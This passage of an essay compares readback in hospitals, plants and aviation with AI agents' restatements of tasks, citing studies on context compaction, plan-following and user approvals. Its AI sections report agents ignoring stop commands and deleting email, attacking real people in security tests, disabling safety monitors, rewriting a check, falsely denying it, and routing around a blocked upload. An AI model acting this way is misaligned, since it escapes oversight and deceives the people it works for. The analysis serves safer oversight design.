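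The trial that best isolates teach-back, however, found no statistically significant benefit. In it, 85 carers learned from a visual aid how much toothpaste to give a child, and about half also did teach-back. The teach-back group came slightly closer to the right amount (*p* = 0.40). Perhaps a picture of the right amount leaves little to misunderstand. Vick and colleagues' meta-analysis of adult patients, cited by Şenol and colleagues, also found no consistent effect on knowledge, although patients became more confident and followed health advice better.

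People who can explain an instruction correctly may still carry it out incorrectly. In the trial of dosing errors at home, 93% of carers in the teach-back group could state the dose, but 30% made some error in measuring it. Most of these errors must have been small, since the average was 1.0% of the dose. For a task like this, it makes sense to have the carer fill the syringe in front of the nurse as well as explain the dose.

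Rosa, Nardin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*. In one study, heart patients who answered correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to return within 30 days (*p* = 0.775). Readmissions fell in some programmes that included teach-back, in one case from 27.0% to 10.2%, but those programmes also changed other parts of patients' care.

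### Exact words and paraphrase in industrial plants

Plant operators use three-part communication, which has the same three steps as a closed loop in a hospital. The US Department of Energy, whose facilities include nuclear sites, set out its version in a 1992 standard. The department prefers that receivers repeat a message verbatim, but lets them paraphrase if they make the intent clear. If the sender mentioned equipment, numbers or positions, the receiver should include them.

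The same standard favors exact words, even though it says that understanding the message matters most. This preference is easier to defend for the instructions operators usually give, which are full of valve names and settings. If the reply is "the valve by the door", the sender can't tell whether the receiver heard "valve fifteen" or "valve fifty".

HPOG's *3-Way Communication*, a fact sheet from a safety group in the oil and gas industry, makes paraphrase the normal reply, but the receiver repeats equipment names, specific instructions and data exactly. This seems the better rule, because exact repetition checks that the receiver heard the details and paraphrase shows whether they understood the message. Lee would say, "I start pump B after pump A is running slowly." The supervisor could check both pump names and also hear that Lee had misunderstood the condition.

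She could also have avoided the problem. HPOG's companion sheet, *Three-Way Communication*, advises senders to use standard terms instead of slang and to avoid putting several actions in one message. "Stop pump A and tell me when it has stopped" would have left Lee with nothing to interpret. Once he reported back, she could have told him to start B.

Workers can also check their own actions aloud, without anyone replying. EC&M's *NFPA 70E Tip* (2019) describes an annex to the American electrical safety standard that lists "self-check with verbalization" separately from three-way communication. An electrician who says "opening breaker twelve" while looking at the label may notice that it reads "thirteen". The FAA now wants pilots to do something similar at runways.

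### The wrong runway at Kennedy airport

On 13 January 2023, American Airlines flight 106, a Boeing 777, was taxiing to runway 4L at New York's Kennedy airport. The ground controller told the crew to cross runway 31L at taxiway K, and the first officer read this back correctly. According to the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024), the captain then missed the turn onto K, continued along a familiar route and crossed 4L instead, where a Delta Boeing 737 had just begun its take-off. An automatic alert prompted the tower controller to cancel the take-off, and the Delta crew stopped after reaching about 105 knots. Nobody was hurt.

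Four minutes passed between the readback and the missed turn. During that time the crew received turbulence warnings and the aircraft's final weights, which arrived late. The first officer had been displaying the airport map on her tablet, but had taken it off its mount to check the take-off figures. The NTSB found that she and the third pilot missed the captain's error because they were busy with other tasks.

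As the pilots remembered it a month later, the captain said "Cleared to cross" and "Clear left" before they crossed, and the first officer answered "Clear right". Neither of them named the runway. If the captain had read the sign and said "Crossing runway four left", the first officer might have remembered reading back "three one left".

The readback had also reassured the ground controller. When he saw the aircraft swing left, he thought it was starting a wide right turn. He told investigators he expected the crew to follow the route because they had read it back correctly. This is only one controller's recollection, but the Haneda investigation has not yet produced such direct evidence that a correct readback can make a sender less watchful.

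After crossing, the captain asked the tower, "The last clearance we were given, we were cleared to cross, is that correct?" When the controller told him where he was, the captain realised his mistake. Asking earlier might not have helped unless he had named the runway. He did have clearance to cross a runway, so a ground controller who thought the aircraft was at 31L could have answered yes.

In 2024 the NTSB recommended that crews say the number of any runway they are about to cross, as shown on the signs. The FAA adopted this as a voluntary recommendation in November 2026 (*FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators*, Aviation International News, 2026). It applies to airlines, charter companies and operators of jointly owned aircraft, unless they have installed a spoken-warning system or equivalent technology. The FAA says the call-out lets crews double-check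 their next move, prevents misunderstandings about what a clearance allows, and leaves a record of their intentions. Severe runway incursions in the United States rose 44% in 2025, although the total number of incursions fell slightly, according to Matt Ryan (*Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, 2026).

The call-out takes a second or two and uses no radio time, so it is much less of a burden than asking the controller to confirm every crossing again. But the pilot has to read the runway number from the sign, because a captain who says "Crossing three one left" from memory will sound right to a colleague who is looking at a tablet. Someone also has to be listening, so the FAA's *Pilot Procedures During Taxiway Operations* (2026) tells crews to coordinate before crossing a hold-short line and when one of them has to work with their head down.

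### How much a second check gains and costs

In the invented example of 1,000 instructions, 991 receivers repeated the instruction correctly, but 11 of them still misunderstood it, a risk of 1.1%. If a second check exposes 80% of those misunderstandings and the sender corrects them, about two remain and the risk falls to about 0.2%.

The 80% may be optimistic. In *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior*, 12 of 105 patients who received routine nursing after surgery failed to master what the nurses taught them, compared with 4 of 105 who had teach-back, a reduction of two-thirds. In the trial of dosing errors at home, the reduction was 44%. Neither figure measures the share of misunderstandings that a check exposes, but they give some idea of what a less successful check might achieve.

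| Misunderstandings exposed | Left out of 11 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2 | 0.2% |
| Two-thirds | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| 44% | 6.2 | 0.6% |

If the check adds five seconds to each exchange, checking all 991 instructions takes about 83 minutes. At the 80% rate, that exposes about nine misunderstandings, or one for every nine minutes of checking. A plant supervisor who gives a few instructions an hour would hardly notice the extra time. In the towers Cardosi studied, a controller gave about 176 substantive messages an hour, so the checks would take up almost 15 minutes of each hour on the frequency.

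Checking only the instructions that people are likely to misinterpret is much more efficient. Suppose 100 of the 991 instructions contain a condition or an ambiguous phrase, and those 100 include eight of the 11 misunderstandings. Checking them takes just over eight minutes, a tenth of the time needed to check all 991, and exposes about six of the misunderstandings. The remaining risk is about 0.5%. This works only if the sender can tell which instructions are risky, and the Haneda controller had no obvious reason to think that "number one" was one of them.

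Paraphrasing also introduces errors. A receiver who understood the instruction may choose a poor word, and the sender then corrects a misunderstanding that never existed. If this happens with 2% of the 980 people who understood, it produces about 20 unnecessary corrections, twice the number of useful ones. Most would only waste time, but a correction can confuse someone who was right. If more than about nine of the 980 (roughly 1%) ended up confused, the check would do more harm than good.

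A paraphrase is also harder for the sender to check. The sender can easily tell "one one thousand" from "one zero thousand", but has to think more about whether "once A is running slowly" means the same as "when A is down". A busy supervisor may accept a paraphrase because it sounds roughly right. Paraphrasing numbers is especially risky. If the instruction is 30 pounds per square inch and the receiver answers "about two bar", the sender has to convert the units before knowing whether the receiver heard correctly.

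### Choosing what to repeat exactly

Receivers should repeat numbers and names exactly, because a small change in the words can mean a different altitude, dose or valve. They should paraphrase the purpose of an instruction and any conditions attached to it, because the main danger there is misinterpretation. If a condition contains a number, they should repeat the number exactly and paraphrase the rest. For example, a pilot who says "I stay at this level until one four three zero, then climb" repeats the exact time and shows that he knows he has to wait.

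When a mistake can't be undone, the receiver should repeat the instruction exactly and also paraphrase it, even if the exchange takes twice as long. If the receiver has to wait or do other work before acting, they should confirm again just before they act. Lee would repeat the instruction word for word and add, "So A has to have stopped completely." At the pump he would read the labels aloud, report that A had stopped, and wait for the supervisor's answer before starting B.

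## What an AI agent's restatement of a task shows

Lee had to hear an instruction over a radio and remember it on the way to the pumps. An AI agent usually receives its instructions as text, which stays in its input while it works, so it rarely gets the words wrong. It can still misinterpret them, lose some during a long job, or do something other than what it said it would. The agent's restatement, its description of the task before or during the work, can expose some of these problems. But an accurate restatement is much weaker evidence than an accurate readback of an altitude.

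### An agent and a pilot, link by link

| Step | Pilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the instruction | Hears it once, over a noisy radio | Gets it as text |
| Repeating it | Needs to have heard it | Can copy it |
| Having the repetition checked | The controller listens within seconds | The user may skim it, or may have left the agent to work alone |
| Keeping the instruction | Remembers it, writes it down or enters it in the flight computer | Has it as text until the software shortens that text |
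| Acting on it | Usually makes one change, which the controller can see on a display | Often takes many steps that the user never sees |
| Reporting | The controller can compare the report with the display | The user may have only the agent's own report |

A pilot who reads back "one zero thousand" has almost certainly heard it. An agent's language model writes its reply from its input text, so it can repeat an instruction just by copying it.

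An office manager might write to an agent, "Archive last year's supplier contracts, but don't touch any that are still in force," and get the reply, "I'll archive last year's supplier contracts and won't touch any that are still in force." The manager can tell from this reply that the whole message arrived, but not whether the agent takes "last year's" to mean contracts signed last year or contracts that ended last year. When the words arrive intact, nearly every misunderstanding is a misinterpretation, and repeating the words correctly does almost nothing to prevent it.

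A manager who asks an AI agent to archive contracts needs to know whether the agent will archive the right ones, not whether language models understand text. An accurate copy of the instruction doesn't show that it will, because an agent that is about to archive the wrong contracts can copy the instruction just as accurately. Palisade Research's *shutdown resistance* describes tests in which models sometimes copied out their instructions faithfully and then reported having done the opposite.

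A paraphrase is more useful than a word-for-word repetition. If the agent replies, "I'll archive every contract signed in 2025, except those whose end date hasn't passed," it has replaced both of the manager's vague phrases with specific criteria the manager can check. A manager who meant contracts that ended in 2025 can then correct the agent.

The same reply also hides a gap in the request. The manager hadn't thought of contracts that have no end date and run until one side cancels. The agent's reply doesn't mention them, but it sounds so complete that the manager has little reason to think of them. An agent can also fill a gap with a guess. "I'll archive the 2025 contracts and remove the duplicates" adds a step that nobody requested, and a manager reading quickly may take it for part of the original task. A person who is guessing may hesitate or sound unsure, but a language model writes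 just as fluently when it guesses, so the wording gives little sign of which parts came from the user.

### Early assumptions that persist

The agent could have asked about the contracts with no end date instead of guessing. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh and colleagues, includes a benchmark of 1,740 tasks meant to measure how well models handle such situations. About a quarter of the tasks are in a category called "disambiguating", and another quarter need no grounding at all. The second group matters because a model that asked about everything would never miss an ambiguity but would waste the user's time.

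It is hard to count accurately how often models ask clarifying questions. Shaikh and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label the function of each turn in a conversation, such as clarifying, repairing or reformulating. On 30 conversations set aside for testing, it scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. For clarifying turns it scored 0.67, based on only seven examples. Comparisons of models and people that rely on such labels can detect large differences but not small ones.

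A model that doesn't ask for missing details has to assume them, and it may keep relying on those assumptions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received a complete request in one message and when they received it in parts over several turns of a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations, across six kinds of task. The models lost some of their ability to do the tasks, but most of the drop came from their becoming less reliable, and they did not recover once they had made a mistake.

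In the office example, the manager might begin with "Archive last year's contracts" and add the exceptions one at a time. If the agent assumed at the start that "last year's" meant signed last year, each later reply could build on that assumption. By the fifth message, its restatement might include "signed in 2025" as though the manager had said it.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation that models are simply unreliable over several turns. They argue that the models are able to do the tasks but perform worse because of a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend. Their method for closing this gap significantly reduced the drop in performance. If they are right, an early paraphrase should help, because it can reveal the gap. If models are simply unreliable over several turns,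 a good restatement in the first turn is weaker evidence of what the agent will do after the fifth.

### How a confirmed limit disappears

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. On a long job, the user's instructions, the agent's notes and everything it has read accumulate until the window is nearly full. The software that runs the agent then usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer has it unless it can find it somewhere else, such as in a file.

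Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported a case of this in February 2026. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction," she wrote, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. Compaction may explain why the agent no longer waited for approval, but not why it carried on after she sent "Stop don't do anything" during the deletions.

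In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user said so. They let it work until compaction, then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30 of them.

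The summary had kept the limit in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left the limit out (37%). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the final message, so they are not 100 independent tests, but the difference is large.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same with seven models and nine tasks, using rules such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The models never broke a rule when they had the full text, but broke one in 30% of cases after the conversation was compacted into a summary. Violations stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38% when it dropped the rule. Chen also had one model write the summary and another do the work. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when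 it worked from a DeepSeek model's.

These summaries were deliberately short, which exaggerates the problem. When Chen raised the length limit from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. The rule's location also mattered. Some software does not compact the system message, a separate set of standing instructions, and violations did not increase when the rule was there. They rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in an ordinary message from the user, which is where a limit agreed during a conversation will normally be.

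#### How many limits survive

Estimates of how many limits survive a summary vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding-agent sessions, and checked which ones the next summary kept.

| Instructions | Kept in the summary |
|---|---|
| Limits that Wang and colleagues inserted into long transcripts | 17% on average |
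| Limits already present in coding jobs (Wang and colleagues) | 28.6% at most |
| How to work, or what not to touch, in real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | About 64% |
| What to build, in the same sessions | 94% |

The best agents probably do better than the 17% suggests. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small open models, and many of their transcripts joined separate conversations on similar topics, so a limit set in the first conversation may have seemed irrelevant by the end. The real sessions are a better guide to everyday coding work. Summaries of those sessions still lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, but only 6% of those about what to build.

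Salle and colleagues think this happens because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can also often work out what it is building by rereading its own files, while an instruction such as "don't touch the contracts still in force" may exist only in the conversation. The loss is hard to notice because the work goes on as before. In their benchmark tests, two models with large context windows scored about the same whether compaction came early or late.

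Repeated compaction loses more of the user's instructions, since each summary starts from the previous one. In one benchmark, agents had to build a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software had told the models to preserve the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

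Agents also break rules for reasons other than compaction. When agents cheated in these tests, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the text. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them for this improved their behaviour.

Software can prevent much of the loss by storing the user's limits separately and adding them to each new summary. Chen's version brought violations in the main test back to 0%, using about 47 tokens (words or parts of words). Wang and colleagues used a small language model to pick out the limits from the user's messages, and it kept more than 90% of them.

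### Stated plans and later actions

An agent may not follow its plan even if it described the plan correctly and still has its instructions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans and then carry out tasks such as fixing software, using websites and finding objects in a simulated household. A program checked whether each run completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs did, depending on the model and type of task.

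In the household tasks, the models kept to 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21% of those with six or seven. An agent can be right to leave its plan, though. If it planned to search three cupboards and finds the cup in the first, it should stop looking, but the program would probably count that as a failure. The program's judgments also agreed only weakly with those of two human raters, who agreed about as weakly with each other.

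Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade the plans for quality. In the household tasks, the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18. A user who approves a plan because it looks sensible may therefore learn little about whether it will work.

Agents are much more consistent over a single step. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decision a model states with the action it takes next. When the models had to label their decision explicitly, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.8% for the other. An earlier measurement put the mismatch at 22 to 26%, mostly because the program that extracted decisions from the models' reasoning often picked options they had considered and rejected, such as calling in "I could call here, but raising is stronger."

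Both results can be true, since a long job contains many decisions. If an agent makes 50 decisions, each with an independent 0.7% chance of differing from what the agent said, the chance of at least one mismatch is $1 - 0.993^{50}$, or about 30%. If the chance per decision is 1.8%, it is about 60%. Many of these mismatches would be harmless, but the user can't tell in advance which ones. A description of the whole task at the start is also very different from a labelled decision just before each action.

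#### Asked separately, and in the middle of the task

An agent may also answer a question about a limit correctly and then not apply the limit. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the tests. The most serious case involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI (2026), nobody suffered real-world harm.

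In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. While working on the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

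Asking a model whether an action would do harm focuses it on the harm. In the middle of a task, the same consideration competes with a goal and a long record of work towards it. A restatement before the work begins is more like the separate question about harm. It can show that the agent can state a limit, but the replay gives reason to doubt that the agent will apply the limit when it gets in the way of the goal. Järviniemi and colleagues chose this situation because something had already gone wrong in it, so their results don't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary office work.

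### Limits read too narrowly or too broadly

In October 2026, OpenAI described two of its agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to do this.

In the first case, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, while it searched there. The agent later treated this as a reason to stop automatic alerts from reaching OpenAI's security team, though the researcher hadn't been talking about alerts. If the researcher had asked for a restatement at the start, "I won't post anything in Slack" would have been correct. Only a question about what else the instruction covered could have revealed the misunderstanding, and the researcher had no reason to ask one.

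*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes a second case, in which one agent told another never to disable the monitor. When the second agent handed the job to a third, it changed this requirement to "as appropriate". Both then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. In radio terms, this was a readback error that would have been easy to catch by comparing the two versions, but no person was doing so. Paraphrase carries a risk here that it did not carry between Lee and the supervisor, because each handover between agents is another chance to soften a limit. Agents passing on a prohibition should keep its exact words, even if they also explain it.

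In another OpenAI case, the company had told a model to report some results only in Slack, but the public instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them publicly. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model posted them to a public website. The model could have restated either instruction perfectly without showing the user which one it would follow.

OpenAI says the monitoring cases may be examples of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The problem occurred in recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, as well as in the older and smaller models used in most of the experiments above.

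### The report at the end

After giving the fentanyl, Sara announces that she has given it. An agent's final message comes at the same point in the exchange, but the doctor can check Sara's report by looking at the patient and the syringe, while the user may have only the message.

Both monitoring cases ended with misleading reports. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which answered the original instruction but left out that alerts were no longer reaching anyone. The second agent reported that it had finished but did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about the monitor, the agent denied having removed it.

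A direct question is normally a good way to deal with a vague report, so the false denial is the more worrying of the two. An automated test might not have helped either, because, as Zorz describes it, the agents had replaced a test that required the monitor to be present with one that required it to be absent. A check on finished work is much less useful if the agent can rewrite the check.

We can't estimate from two cases how often agents report falsely. OpenAI closely monitors its own agents, while most users have no comparable way to notice a report that sounds right but omits something, so the known cases are probably a small and unusual sample.

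A report can also mislead when the agent isn't hiding anything. After compaction, an agent writes its report from a summary of its work, which may leave out things it did. If the summary also leaves out a limit on the task, the agent can't report having broken it. In the office example, the agent might write "All contracts signed in 2025 are now in the archive," without mentioning that the manager had asked it to leave some of them alone.

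The detail in a report matters as much as its honesty. If an agent reports only "Done", the manager has nothing to check against the instruction, just as a controller has nothing to check when a pilot answers only "roger". From "Archived 212 contracts, including 14 with no end date", the manager can see that the agent chose to archive contracts with no end date, a decision the manager never made. The report comes after the action, like the check-backs of nurses who repeated an order once they had given the drug, but the manager can still restore the 14 contracts, whereas a doctor can't undo an injection.

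### What restatements are good for

Restatements are worth having because they take so little time to read. If reading one takes the user 20 seconds and a misread task wastes half an hour, restatements save time overall when they prevent more than one such mistake in every 90 tasks. Vague requests are common enough that a careful paraphrase should often do better than that. The user can also take time to compare the restatement with the original request, whereas a controller hears the readback only once.

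Restating a limit during the work may help to preserve it. Wang and colleagues noticed that some coding agents repeated a limit while working, which put it back into the recent text. The researchers think this is one reason more limits survived in the coding jobs than in the transcripts where they had inserted limits. When they kept only the last five turns, 17.5% of the limits in the coding jobs survived, compared with at most 0.4% of the inserted ones.

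Compaction also makes an echo more informative, because the agent can then copy the limit only if the summary kept it. At the start of a job, it can copy the limit from its input regardless of what it will go on to do. In 75 of the 100 sessions in the inbox experiment, an agent asked after compaction what it must not do would have had no record of the limit. It might still have guessed correctly, since waiting for approval is a natural rule for deleting email, and nobody seems to have tested asking. If the answer was wrong or missing, the user would at least have known to repeat the instruction. When Wang and colleagues repeated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

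## Confirming a task with an AI agent in practice

An agent can repeat an instruction and still misread it, so a user learns more from a confirmation with details they can check. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent, "Clean up the old customer records." The agent replies, "I'll clean up the old customer records," and starts work. The manager can't tell from this reply whether the agent is deleting the records, archiving them or merging duplicates, or whether it takes "old" to mean customers who joined long ago or those who have stopped buying.

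A useful confirmation takes longer, because the agent has to look in the database before it writes one.

| Part | What the agent writes | What the manager might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Records affected | "I'll delete 4,812 of the 31,067 customers in the live database. None has ordered since 2020." | She wanted to archive them, or expected a few hundred |
| What it will leave alone | "I'll keep 143 other inactive customers who have unpaid invoices or open complaints." | Customers with a warranty should stay too |
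| Assumptions | "I'm assuming you don't need their order histories." | The accountant does |
| Stopping conditions | "I'll stop if a customer on the list places an order." | The agent should also stop if another system uses the record |
| First step that can't be undone | "Deletion is permanent. I'll send you the list and wait for your answer before I start." | She thought she could restore the records |

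The number of records is probably the most valuable detail. It wasn't in the request, so the agent can't have copied it, and a manager who expected a few hundred will quickly notice the discrepancy. The exceptions matter because people are bad at noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest errors for both to detect.

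Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried a similar layout for finished work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Twelve people judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They correctly judged 65% of the wrong answers when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. In a final study, also with 12 people, an improved version helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident than with the older display. A tidy confirmation could likewise reassure the sales manager even when it contains an error.

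### When the agent should ask

The agent could have asked what "old" meant instead of stating an assumption, but only if it had noticed that the word was unclear. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six models software problems, either in full or in a summary that left out important details. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. The table shows what four of them did when the prompt included a statement that asking was critical to success.

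| Model | Vague tasks where it failed to ask | Complete tasks where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Llama missed few of the vague tasks only because it asked about nearly everything. In a separate test, where the models had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on vague problems reached 89% of its rate on complete ones. It explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered from the code, and gained only slightly more information. Likewise, the sales manager's agent should count the records itself and ask her only about what it can't find in the database, such as whether the accountant needs them.

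Newer models also gain a great deal from asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each with an incomplete request and a simulated client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so the results don't show how readily agents ask without being told to.

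Needless questions waste the user's time and may teach the user to answer without thinking. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that looks for disagreements between several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. *LHAW* (2026) recommends asking only when the benefit of the information outweighs the disruption of asking, but does not measure that disruption.

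Even a rough estimate of the time involved can help the agent decide whether to ask. If a question takes the manager one minute and restoring wrongly deleted records takes five hours, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above one in 300. If the worst outcome is a badly named file that takes two minutes to fix, it should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

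Agents don't seem to weigh the possible damage like this. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 69 kinds of maintenance task, many of them deletions and clean-ups. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would do little harm and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. How clearly the user named the target mattered far more. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object in about 10% of runs if the instruction identified a single object, and in 75% if it gave only a vague description, such as "the old one".

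The agents asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software that ran it. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software but 10.5% in another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software makes asking easier by giving the agent a specific tool for it. None of the three models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and the agents ran without approval prompts, so these figures are a warning about unsupervised use, not an estimate of everyday error rates.

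Agents are especially unlikely to ask about limits that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents finished 77.5% of runs when the instructions left out the limits, about as many as with full instructions, but kept within the limits in only 4.7%. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised this to just 9.4%. When the goal was missing instead, answers would have raised the agents' success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. An agent often gets stuck when it doesn't know the goal, but it can keep working without knowing a limit. It wouldn't be at fault for breaking a rule it never received, but the customers' records would still be gone. The agent's list of what it will leave alone gives the manager a chance to add the missing rule.

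Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for useful questions and penalised for needless ones during training asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training. Agents can also group their questions to make them less disruptive, as some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study requested.

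### The person who approves the plan

The person approving an agent's plan performs the hearback, and software can make this easier. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent writes its plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the steps, and the agent doesn't start until the user presses "Accept Plan". If it later needs a new plan, it must get approval again. A separate guard checks each action. The agent can scroll through a page freely but needs approval to upload a file. A click might be harmless or might buy something, so a language model decides whether it needs the user's approval.

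Approving an agent's plan protects users only if they read it carefully and the agent follows it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers put considerable effort into planning with agents but rarely watched them work. When reviewing the results, they relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. This is risky because agents often depart from their stated plans.

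Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people examine plans more closely than individual actions. Users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of requests for single actions. Neither figure measures how many mistakes they catch, since most single actions are probably safe and a user may reject a plan after changing their mind.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated reviewer. Still, this decline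 closely resembles the loss of attention that controllers risk when nearly every readback is correct.

Other studies also find that people approve requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request had been uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. The sales manager would learn very little from a request to run a database script, but she would understand what she was approving if the request said "Permanently delete 4,812 customers".

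A pilot has to remember a clearance, so researchers recommend no more than three or four items at a time. A manager can reread an agent's 30-step plan, but she may skim past the step that deletes the records. Controllers can split a long clearance, though this takes more airtime. Splitting the plan into 30 requests uses up the manager's attention, and she may approve the deletion without reading it. It is probably better to have her approve one short confirmation at the start and the list of customers just before deletion, and to let the agent do the harmless work in between without asking. Some tools already do this with a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can act without approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced the number of approval requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

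### Limits that software enforces

If the manager only tells the agent not to delete certain records, she relies on it to remember and follow that instruction. Software permissions are more dependable. If the agent's database account can read and archive records but can't delete them, the records are safe even if the agent loses the instruction. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the live database and its backups. An account with access only to the test environment would probably have prevented this.

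Permissions are often too broad to capture what the user wants. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. An agent with permission to delete customer records can delete the wrong ones. The manager could instead have the software save the 4,812 customer numbers she approved and block the agent from deleting any others. She would still have to check the list, because the software would enforce it even if it were wrong.

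A blocked agent may also try to complete the task another way. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer, an AI system that examines each action, stopped it. In the test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the reviewer blocked 89%, far more than the human testers did, but it let through 116. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because they often make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an AI reviewer they may have little control over. A fixed permission is a better safeguard for the few things that must never happen, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

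#### Confirming again after a change

The manager approves the list on Monday, but the agent doesn't start deleting until Thursday. On Wednesday, one of the 4,812 customers places an order. A system like Magentic-UI, which asks again when the agent makes a new plan, might not ask here because the plan hasn't changed. The agent should search the database again just before deleting anything. If the new list matches the approved one, the agent can go ahead. If not, it should show the manager only the differences, which she is much more likely to read than the whole list.

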